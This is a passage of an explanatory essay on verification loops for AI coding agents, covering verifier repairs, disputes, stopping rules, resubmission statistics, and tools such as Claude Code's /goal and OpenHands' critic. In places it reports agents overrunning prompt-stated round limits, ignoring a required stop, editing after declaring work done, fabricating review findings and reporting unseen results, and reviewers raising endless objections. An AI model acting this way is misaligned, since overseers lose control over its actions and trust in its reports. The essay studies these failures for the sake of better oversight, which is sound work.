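A veto on one action usually causes fewer problems than a veto on finished work, because the verifier has a narrower question to judge and the builder can usually try another approach immediately. But approving every action doesn't establish that the result is right. The hotel's builder could write the faulty refund code without ever requesting permission to leave its sandbox.

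### Should the verifier repair what it finds?

The argument for letting the verifier make repairs is speed. The verifier already has a probe that exposes the fault, and it may know the cause. Handing the findings back to the builder takes time and can fail, as in the run described earlier where GLM-5.2 received a correct diagnosis but ran out of time. Many AI reviewers already propose repairs. Zhong and colleagues found that 87.7% of AI comments on human-written code named a weakness and proposed a correction without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments.

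A verifier that checks its own repair may repeat the same mistake in the test. Suppose it corrects a hotel's refund deadline by counting back from noon instead of midnight, but uses noon on the server, whose clock is two hours behind the hotel's. The hotel now refunds guests until two in the afternoon. If the verifier's new probe also uses the server's clock, the probe will pass and the error will go unnoticed.

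This objection holds even if models don't favor their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models would accept corrections to their own drafts that a program had already confirmed were valid. Models that had written the draft accepted the corrections about as often as models seeing it for the first time. The drafts had to follow simple instructions, such as writing everything in capital letters, so the result may not carry over to a refund rule. Still, it suggests that the problem is less that models favor their own work than that they overlook the same thing twice.

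A false alarm also does more harm when the verifier can repair code, because a mistaken repair puts a fault into sound code rather than just wasting some time, as a mistaken comment would. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's contest programs and broke more of them than it repaired.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the reviewer drafts a patch and the author decides whether to apply it. Such patches have a poor record so far. In Zhong and colleagues' data, authors adopted 16.6% of the code suggested by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of the code suggested by people. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity.

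*ExecCritic* (2026), a system for repairing code, completely separates testing from repair. One agent writes a test, the harness runs it and keeps it unchanged, and another agent repairs the code. The repair agent cannot edit the test, so it can't weaken it to make its code pass, though the paper acknowledges that both agents can still misread the request in the same way.

For most work, the verifier should report the fault, the probe and the likely cause, and leave the repair to the builder, because a separate check of the repair matters more than speed. If the owner lets the verifier fix small mechanical faults, such as a missing import, the harness should treat the verifier as the builder of those lines and send them to another verifier with a fresh context.

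### Settling a dispute

When the builder disputes a finding, more discussion is a poor way to decide who is right, because models can end up agreeing on a wrong answer. In the code-review experiment by Qiu and Gill, one reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful concerns. The critic, which was supposed to challenge the review, accepted them all and added another doubtful bug. A grading model judged three of the five resulting comments to be fabricated.

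Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case where more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security hole, even though some had been explicitly told to attack the claim. A single test showed that the hole did not exist.

The best evidence in a dispute is therefore a failure that someone else can reproduce. For the refund fault, the verifier would supply commands that book a Friday stay, set the clock to nine on Wednesday morning, cancel the booking and print the refund. It would also state the expected amount and the criterion that requires it.

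The harness should run those commands itself, because a model may report results that it never saw. *AnyPoC* (2026), a system for confirming suspected bugs, uses a separate checker that works out what signal the bug should produce, tries to trigger the bug, and then looks for that signal in the new output. The checker could not reproduce one reported error, in which a program supposedly cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits, so it looked more closely at the original logs and rejected the claim. A checker should also check whether the demonstration is realistic, since almost any program will fail under settings that nobody uses.

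If the failure is real and violates a mandatory criterion, the builder has to fix it, however good its explanation. If the verifier can't reproduce the failure, the finding should normally become only a comment. Serious faults that are hard to trigger, such as two guests booking the same room at the same instant, have to be an exception. A third model can help with these if it starts with a fresh context and receives the criterion, the code and each side's evidence. It should have to cite the lines that allow or prevent the double booking, because its vote alone would add little.

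Other disputes are about what the criterion means, and no test can settle those. Suppose a guest is due to arrive on the Sunday in October when the clocks go back. Forty-eight hours before noon that Sunday is 1 p.m. on Friday, but two calendar days before is noon on Friday. If the guest cancels at 12:30 p.m. on Friday, the builder and verifier can agree on what the program does and still disagree about whether it is right, which only the owner can decide.

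### Referring it to a person

People can supply intentions and local knowledge that no model has, and some evidence links their involvement to better outcomes. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.20% of those reviewed only by AI agents and 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the difference to noisy AI feedback, but the comparison can't establish that, because people may choose to review the changes they already care about and leave the rest to AI agents.

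Human reviewers also become less attentive over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research on people who trust AI suggestions too much, and on a trend towards less vigilance or more rubber-stamping in code review. Before introducing Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues noticed that some users approved commands without understanding them, and that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had given standing permission for every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

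An owner who gets 720 requests will probably stop reading them, so the verifier should refer a question to her only when her answer could change the verdict, the same limit suggested earlier for reporting ambiguities. For the October booking, she needs to see the criterion, the two possible deadlines and which one the page uses now.

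## Deciding who ends the review

Somebody needs the authority to end the review. Suppose the hotel's builder corrects the refund deadline. The verifier confirms the correction but objects that the page doesn't say how long a refund takes to arrive. The builder adds a sentence to explain this, and the verifier then requests a test of the new sentence. The owner wanted neither the sentence nor the test, and her cancellation page is still offline.

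Controlling the end of a review involves three separate powers:

- keeping the review open, by sending the work back for another round
- declaring the work done, so that it goes into use
- setting the budget, meaning the rounds, time or money that the review may use

A verifier that can only keep the review open may waste money, but it can't expose the hotel's guests to a fault by declaring the work done too early. If nobody ends the review, it stops when the budget runs out, so the owner has to decide beforehand what happens to unfinished work.

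In the standard critic design that Zhang and colleagues tested, the critic can end the review by approving the work. If the critic finds faults, the builder revises the work and nobody reviews the revision. This oddly gives the builder final authority over work that the critic found faulty.

### Who could control the ending

| Who decides | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
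| The builder | It knows what it has left unfinished, and asking it costs almost nothing | It stops when its own checks pass, even if they repeat its mistake |
| The verifier | It has looked for faults that the builder missed | It can always look for one more |
| A fixed limit | The review certainly ends, at a known maximum cost | The limit takes no account of the state of the work |
| An outside party, such as the owner | She bears the cost of both a fault and a delay | She may be slow to answer, or approve without looking |

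In an ordinary session with a coding agent, the builder decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes such a session as a loop that ends when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information. This is fine for a small task that a person will check anyway, but risky for unattended work, since nearly half of the first self-checks that passed in Luo and colleagues' command-line study were wrong.

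A written rule doesn't restrain a model much if the same model enforces it. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied the logs of nine features in seven projects, produced with Claude Code under such rules. After each block of tasks, the main agent had to compare the files with an earlier inventory and stop if anything had changed that no task had declared. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11. Most of the changes came from the researchers' requests or the computing environment, so continuing may often have been harmless, but the rule still required the agent to stop.

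Limits on the number of rounds have the same weakness. Abdo and Brom cite work by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops ran past limits that appeared only in the prompt. One loop with a limit of 30 iterations reached 67. The harness should therefore count the rounds in ordinary code.

A counter can still stop the review at the wrong moment. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that a counter can't detect that rounds four, five and six all produced essentially the same text. It proposes a stopping rule based on the content, backed by the critic's approval and a hard limit. But work that has stopped changing may still be wrong, so such a rule is better for identifying a stalled review than for accepting the result.

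Under the managerial independence that IEEE requires, the reviewing organisation decides what to examine and when, but the acquirer decides on acceptance. The same division of authority suits AI verifiers. The verifier can keep the review open, the owner can set the budget and the conditions for acceptance, and the harness can apply them.

### What resubmission does to a verdict

Giving the builder unlimited attempts can make even a good verifier's approvals unreliable. Suppose the builder submits 1,000 pieces of work, 600 sound and 400 faulty. In each round, the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of faulty work and wrongly rejects 20% of sound work. After one round it has accepted 480 sound pieces and 40 faulty ones, so 92% of the accepted work is sound.

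If the builder can resubmit rejected work unchanged, for up to ten rounds in total, and the verifier's mistakes are independent between rounds, a faulty piece stays out only if the verifier rejects it all ten times. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The verifier therefore eventually accepts about 65% of the faulty pieces, or about 261 of the 400. It also accepts nearly all of the 600 sound pieces, so only 70% of the accepted work is sound, compared with 60% if there were no verifier.

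This can happen even when the builder is honest. It may reword a comment, reorganise a function or attempt a repair that fails, and each time the verifier gets another chance to miss the original fault. The same thing happens if the harness starts a new review whenever the previous one times out.

Carrying findings forward is a better defence than limiting the number of attempts. If the verifier once showed that a Wednesday-morning cancellation gets no refund, a later report that omits the problem should not erase that finding. It stays open until the harness reruns the probe on a new version and the guest gets the refund.

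### Requiring several passes

Another remedy is to accept work only after it passes three reviews in a row. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, a faulty piece has a 0.1³ chance of passing, or one in a thousand, but a sound piece has only a 0.8³ chance, or 51%. Of the 600 sound pieces, the verifier now accepts about 307 and rejects the other 293.

The rule also can't catch a mistake that the verifier always makes itself. Suppose the 40 faulty pieces that got through the first round all count the refund deadline from midnight, and the verifier always does the same. All 40 then pass three times. If the verifier's false rejections are still random, it accepts 307 sound pieces and 40 faulty ones, so 88% of the accepted work is sound, which is a lower share than after a single round.

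| Rule | Sound work accepted | Share of accepted work that is sound, with independent mistakes | The same share when the verifier always misses the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Up to ten reviews of unchanged work | Nearly 100% | 70% | 94% |
| Three passes in a row | 51% | 99.9% | 88% |

Resubmission does no damage in the last column because the verifier catches the other 360 faulty pieces every time. Real verifiers fall somewhere between the two columns. In Song's experiment, two fresh sessions of the same model found some different errors, but both missed 57% of the planted errors. Before requiring repeated passes, the owner should run the verifier several times on known faults to see whether later runs catch what the first one missed.

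Systems that write mathematical proofs require a proof to pass verification a set number of times. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof and try to improve it. The same model, given different instructions, then checked the proof and listed critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional step removed mistaken complaints, the model revised its proof, and the process repeated. The system accepted a proof only if it passed the verifier five times.

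The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models. The models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each picked the best of 32 attempts. However, Huang and Yang didn't test what the five passes contributed apart from the repeated repairs and the extra computing. They report that their verifier seldom missed critical errors and that running it again would very likely catch one it had missed, but they have no measurements to support this.

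To reduce false rejections, their system also encourages the model to rewrite a passage when it disagrees with an objection, so that the next reader won't misunderstand it. This makes sense for a proof, because the written argument is itself the product. In code, a clearer comment might only make a wrong refund rule more persuasive.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reran the system with its published settings. A proof that failed any check went back for repair, and the count of passes reset to zero. A run ended without a solution after ten failed checks in a row or after 30 iterations. The researchers ran the process up to 100 times in parallel, until at least one run returned a solution. For two advanced problems, no run returned one.

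This design's ability to return nothing is a strength, but the parallel runs bring back the resubmission problem. If a wrong proof had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all five checks in one run, it would have almost a 1 in 10 chance of passing them all in at least one of 100 independent runs.

### When another round brings a real repair

Resubmission looks so harmful in the calculation because the work there never improves between rounds. If the builder uses the findings to fix the work, another round can be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Terminal-Bench, with their usual seven builders and a cheap critic that saw the task and the changes. Without a critic, the builders solved 56.8% of the tasks.

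| Review | Tasks solved | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The second round added 2.9 points for 14 cents, while the third and fourth together added half a point for 16 cents. Half a point is about three runs out of nearly 600, so the later rounds may have added nothing. These gains are averages, and results differed widely between builders. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

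Four critics in one round did about as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. The critics cost about 14 cents per run either way, so the saving came from the builder, which received all the findings together and revised once instead of restarting after every round. None of the critics saw the others' reports, and an objection from any of them sent the work back. But nobody reviewed the revision, so a repair that broke something else was accepted. An owner who can afford two rounds could use several critics in the first and one in the second to check the repair.

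Gains also shrink quickly in question answering. In *SEPAL* (2026), the first exchange with a critic raised accuracy from 72.59% to 75.91%, which was 89.2% of the gain after four exchanges. The first exchange corrected 6.50% of all answers and changed 3.19% from right to wrong. By the fourth exchange, these totals had risen to 7.79% and 4.07%, so new errors cancelled about two-thirds of the later corrections. The extra exchanges helped on one set of questions and lowered accuracy on another.

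A model that revises its own work without outside evidence gains even less. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes of self-revision and found that it stopped helping after the first. It recommends using the compute for independent attempts or external verification instead.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a formula for when another repair is worthwhile. Let b be the probability that the current version is sound, α the chance that a repair makes a faulty version sound, and β the chance that it spoils a sound one. The expected change in the probability of having sound work is

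(1 − b)α − bβ

The first term is the gain from fixing a faulty version, and the second is the loss from damaging a sound one. They cancel when b = α/(α + β). On average, another repair helps when b is below that level and does harm when b is above it.

Suppose that the hotel's builder fixes 30% of faulty versions and spoils 10% of sound ones. The break-even level is then 0.3/0.4, or 75%. With the verifier from the resubmission example, and 60% of submissions sound, the two verdicts lead to opposite decisions:

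- After a rejection, the work has a 25% chance of being sound. A repair raises this by 20 percentage points.
- After an acceptance, the chance is 92%. A further repair would lower it by about 7 points.

If the builder's first submissions were instead sound 95% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, rejected work would still have an 81% chance of being sound, so a repair based on that verdict alone would probably do harm. As builders improve, there is more reason for the harness to confirm a finding by reproducing it before requesting a repair.

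In a stress test on school arithmetic problems, stopping by this rule left 60.6 percentage points more solutions correct than always making five repairs, and it needed an average of only 0.72 repairs. The gain was this large because repairs can do so much damage under harsh conditions. In some of the researchers' experiments, they spoiled close to 94% of sound solutions. The researchers also show that a verifier's acceptance rate can keep rising while the share of sound work falls, so more passes don't prove that the work is improving.

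The method needs estimates of α and β, which Wu and colleagues made from up to 300 labelled examples of work before and after repair. It also treats repeated verdicts on the same version as independent. They propose a more cautious rule for when the estimates are unreliable. The verifier checks both the current version and the new one, and the new one replaces the current one only if it does better by a sufficient margin. The hotel owner can apply a simpler form of this rule by saving every version and never assuming that the latest is the best.

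### Reviewers that never run out of objections

Reviewers often find something to change in work that is already good enough. Imbue (2026) took 15 tasks on which the builder's code already passed every test and had an AI reviewer examine it. The reviewer raised issues on eight tasks. Six were requests for more tests, and the other two were real problems or possible edge cases. When another agent addressed the issues, the code for most of the tasks stayed correct, but one task failed because the agent had changed more than the issue required.

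A reviewer that rejects a correct patch may still be pointing to a real defect. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 cases in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a correct patch. In 18, the reviewer named a real defect that was also in the project's official fix. In another five, it named a real defect outside the request, although the researchers often disagreed about which defects belonged in that group. Only one finding described a defect that didn't exist.

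Almost all software has some real defect, so a verifier that may block on any defect can keep the review open forever. Requiring evidence doesn't solve this, since 216 of the 232 rejections in that study, counting both right and wrong ones, came with a reproduction. The verifier also needs a rule that only a breach of a mandatory acceptance criterion, or damage that the change itself caused, can keep the review open. It can report everything else as a comment.

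A reviewer's instructions can make endless objections more or less likely. Zhang and colleagues told their critics to withhold approval if a probe was inconclusive or the requirement ambiguous. That is reasonable when the harness allows one round, but with unlimited rounds it would keep the review open over questions that no repair can settle. By contrast, Abdo and Brom gave their reviewer a closed list of defects to look for and told it that "no defect found" was the answer expected most of the time.

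Even so, first reviews in four of their projects reported a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. Their workflow did not require second reviews, but three projects had 51 of them. Of the second reviews that followed a report with no blocking findings, six found blocking defects in the revised document. The reviewer may have missed these defects earlier, or the revisions may have introduced them. In either case, a rule that ends all checking after one clean report, even if the document later changes, would have missed them.

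Builders can also keep working after a task is finished. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked models to tidy code that was already clean. Every model kept editing for several turns, and some agents resumed editing after declaring the task done.

Reviews can also run long for reasons other than trivial objections. Contrast Security, which sells security software, describes a run that never converged because code in one function had to agree with a security control in another, and the agent kept revising one file at a time. The company advises handing the work to a person if the number of blocking findings hasn't fallen between the last two rounds. This rule is useful, but the count can also stay at one because the builder fixed a fault and the verifier then found a different one. The harness should therefore also check whether the same finding remains from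 one round to the next.

### Authority without evidence in Claude Code's /goal

Claude Code's `/goal` command (2026) lets a separate model decide when the builder may stop. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and Claude starts working. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason:

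- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the builder receives the reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the run and records the goal as achieved.
- "Impossible" ends the run and records the goal as failed.

The evaluator therefore decides whether the work continues or is done. But it can't run commands or open files, so its only evidence is what the builder has shown in the conversation. Anthropic calls it a fresh model, which is correct in that it didn't do the work, but it reads the builder's whole conversation, so it doesn't have a fresh context.

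Suppose the hotel owner sets the goal that refunds follow the 48-hour rule and all tests pass. The builder writes its midnight test, runs it and gets a pass. The evaluator sees the real command and output, and probably answers "met". It could detect if the builder had never run the tests or if one had failed, but it can't try a Wednesday-morning cancellation itself.

Several other events can end or interrupt the run. The user can clear or replace the goal. An error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, also clears it. After other errors, the harness retries or pauses. If the builder replies for several turns without using any tools, the harness treats the run as stalled and returns control to the user with the goal still set.

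The user can set a limit by writing it into the condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns". The builder then reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. This check is weaker than a counter in the harness. A run that stopped only because it reached the limit also has no separate verdict, so an evaluator that reads the condition literally could record the run as "achieved" even though the tests still fail.

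`/goal` is still useful when one command's output settles the question. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of raising a web page's performance score to 90 or above, with a limit of five tries. The main risk there is that the builder will stop too early, and an evaluator that reads the score can prevent that. For the refund page, the owner could instead use a Stop hook, a check that runs whenever the builder tries to finish. The hook could run a script that starts a clean sandbox and runs hidden tests there. The decision to end the run would then depend on evidence that the builder didn't choose.

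### OpenHands' critic

OpenHands, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, uses a small model to score a run while the builder is still working. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes how a low score can stop the run early or make the agent try again. This power is less dangerous than `/goal`'s, because stopping a run doesn't put anything into use. A wrong decision wastes an attempt that might have succeeded.

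A system can use the same score to decide when an attempt is good enough. In OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), "early stopping" means accepting the first attempt whose score passes a threshold. On SWE-bench Verified tasks where at least one attempt had succeeded and at least one had failed, this did 17.7 percentage points better than picking an attempt at random, and it needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. Because the test left out tasks where every attempt had failed, it is weak evidence about tasks that the builder can't solve, where every acceptance is a mistake.

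The critic reads the record of the run and doesn't test the program. OpenHands trained it on real sessions, partly by checking whether the code an agent wrote was still there later. If we pick one successful and one unsuccessful session at random, the critic gives the successful one the higher score 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Critics trained only on benchmark data did slightly worse than guessing. A score of this quality can help us decide which runs to give more computing time, but it is too weak for us to rely on when deciding whether the hotel's refund page is done.

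OpenHands' other tools make it easier to report failure honestly. The testing agent changes its approach after several different attempts fail. If the new approaches also fail, it reports what it couldn't verify. Another tool repairs and resubmits a change until every check passes, and keeps the change marked as a draft until then.

### A stopping rule in full

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends that every automated loop end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and that an error or an exhausted budget never count as success. Of the 50 published loops it examined, 74% named their end states. The paper doesn't test whether those loops work better, but the difference between success and the other end states matters to an owner who sees only that a run has finished.

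The following rule for the hotel's cancellation page combines that advice with the results above. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. **Budget.** Before the work starts, the owner allows up to three reviews, with a revision after the first and another after the second, and sets a spending limit. The harness counts both and keeps the counts if the session restarts. It sets aside enough money for a review after each revision, so that no repair goes live unchecked.
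2. **Versions.** Each review covers one saved version. The builder can't resubmit an unchanged version. If a review fails for technical reasons, the harness may restart it, but all findings carry over.
3. **Keeping the review open.** The verifier can send the work back only for a reproduced breach of a mandatory criterion, or for reproduced damage that the change caused elsewhere. Requests for extra tests, better wording or new features become comments. The verifier refers a serious fault that it can't reproduce to the owner.
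4. **Later reviews.** The harness reruns the probe for every earlier finding, including those that the builder has already fixed. In Alenezi's tests, a policy that stopped checking a finding after its first success never noticed when the fault came back. The verifier then looks for new damage and checks any mandatory criterion that still lacks evidence.
5. **Declaring the work done.** The harness accepts a version as soon as there is evidence for every mandatory criterion and no blocking finding is open. The builder can't withdraw a finding, and the verifier can't ask for another round to deal with comments. If the builder changes the code after acceptance, the acceptance lapses.
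6. **Handing over early.** The harness stops and asks the owner if the same blocking finding survives two revisions, if the two models disagree about what a criterion means, or if a missing password or service prevents a decisive check. It records the run as "stalled" in the first case and "blocked" in the others.
7. **Running out of budget.** If the money or the reviews run out while a blocking finding is open or a mandatory criterion remains unverified, the harness records the run as "exhausted" and accepts nothing. The old page stays online. The owner receives the best saved version, which may not be the latest, with the command that reproduces each open fault and a list of what nobody has verified. She can pay for more reviews, change the request, fix the problem another way or accept the named faults. If she doesn't answer, the new page stays offline.

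Suppose that after the third review the refunds are correct, but two guests who click at the same moment can still book the same cancelled room. The owner might decide this is rare enough for reception to handle by phone for a month. The harness would then record that she accepted that version with a known fault, and leave the verdict as "reject".
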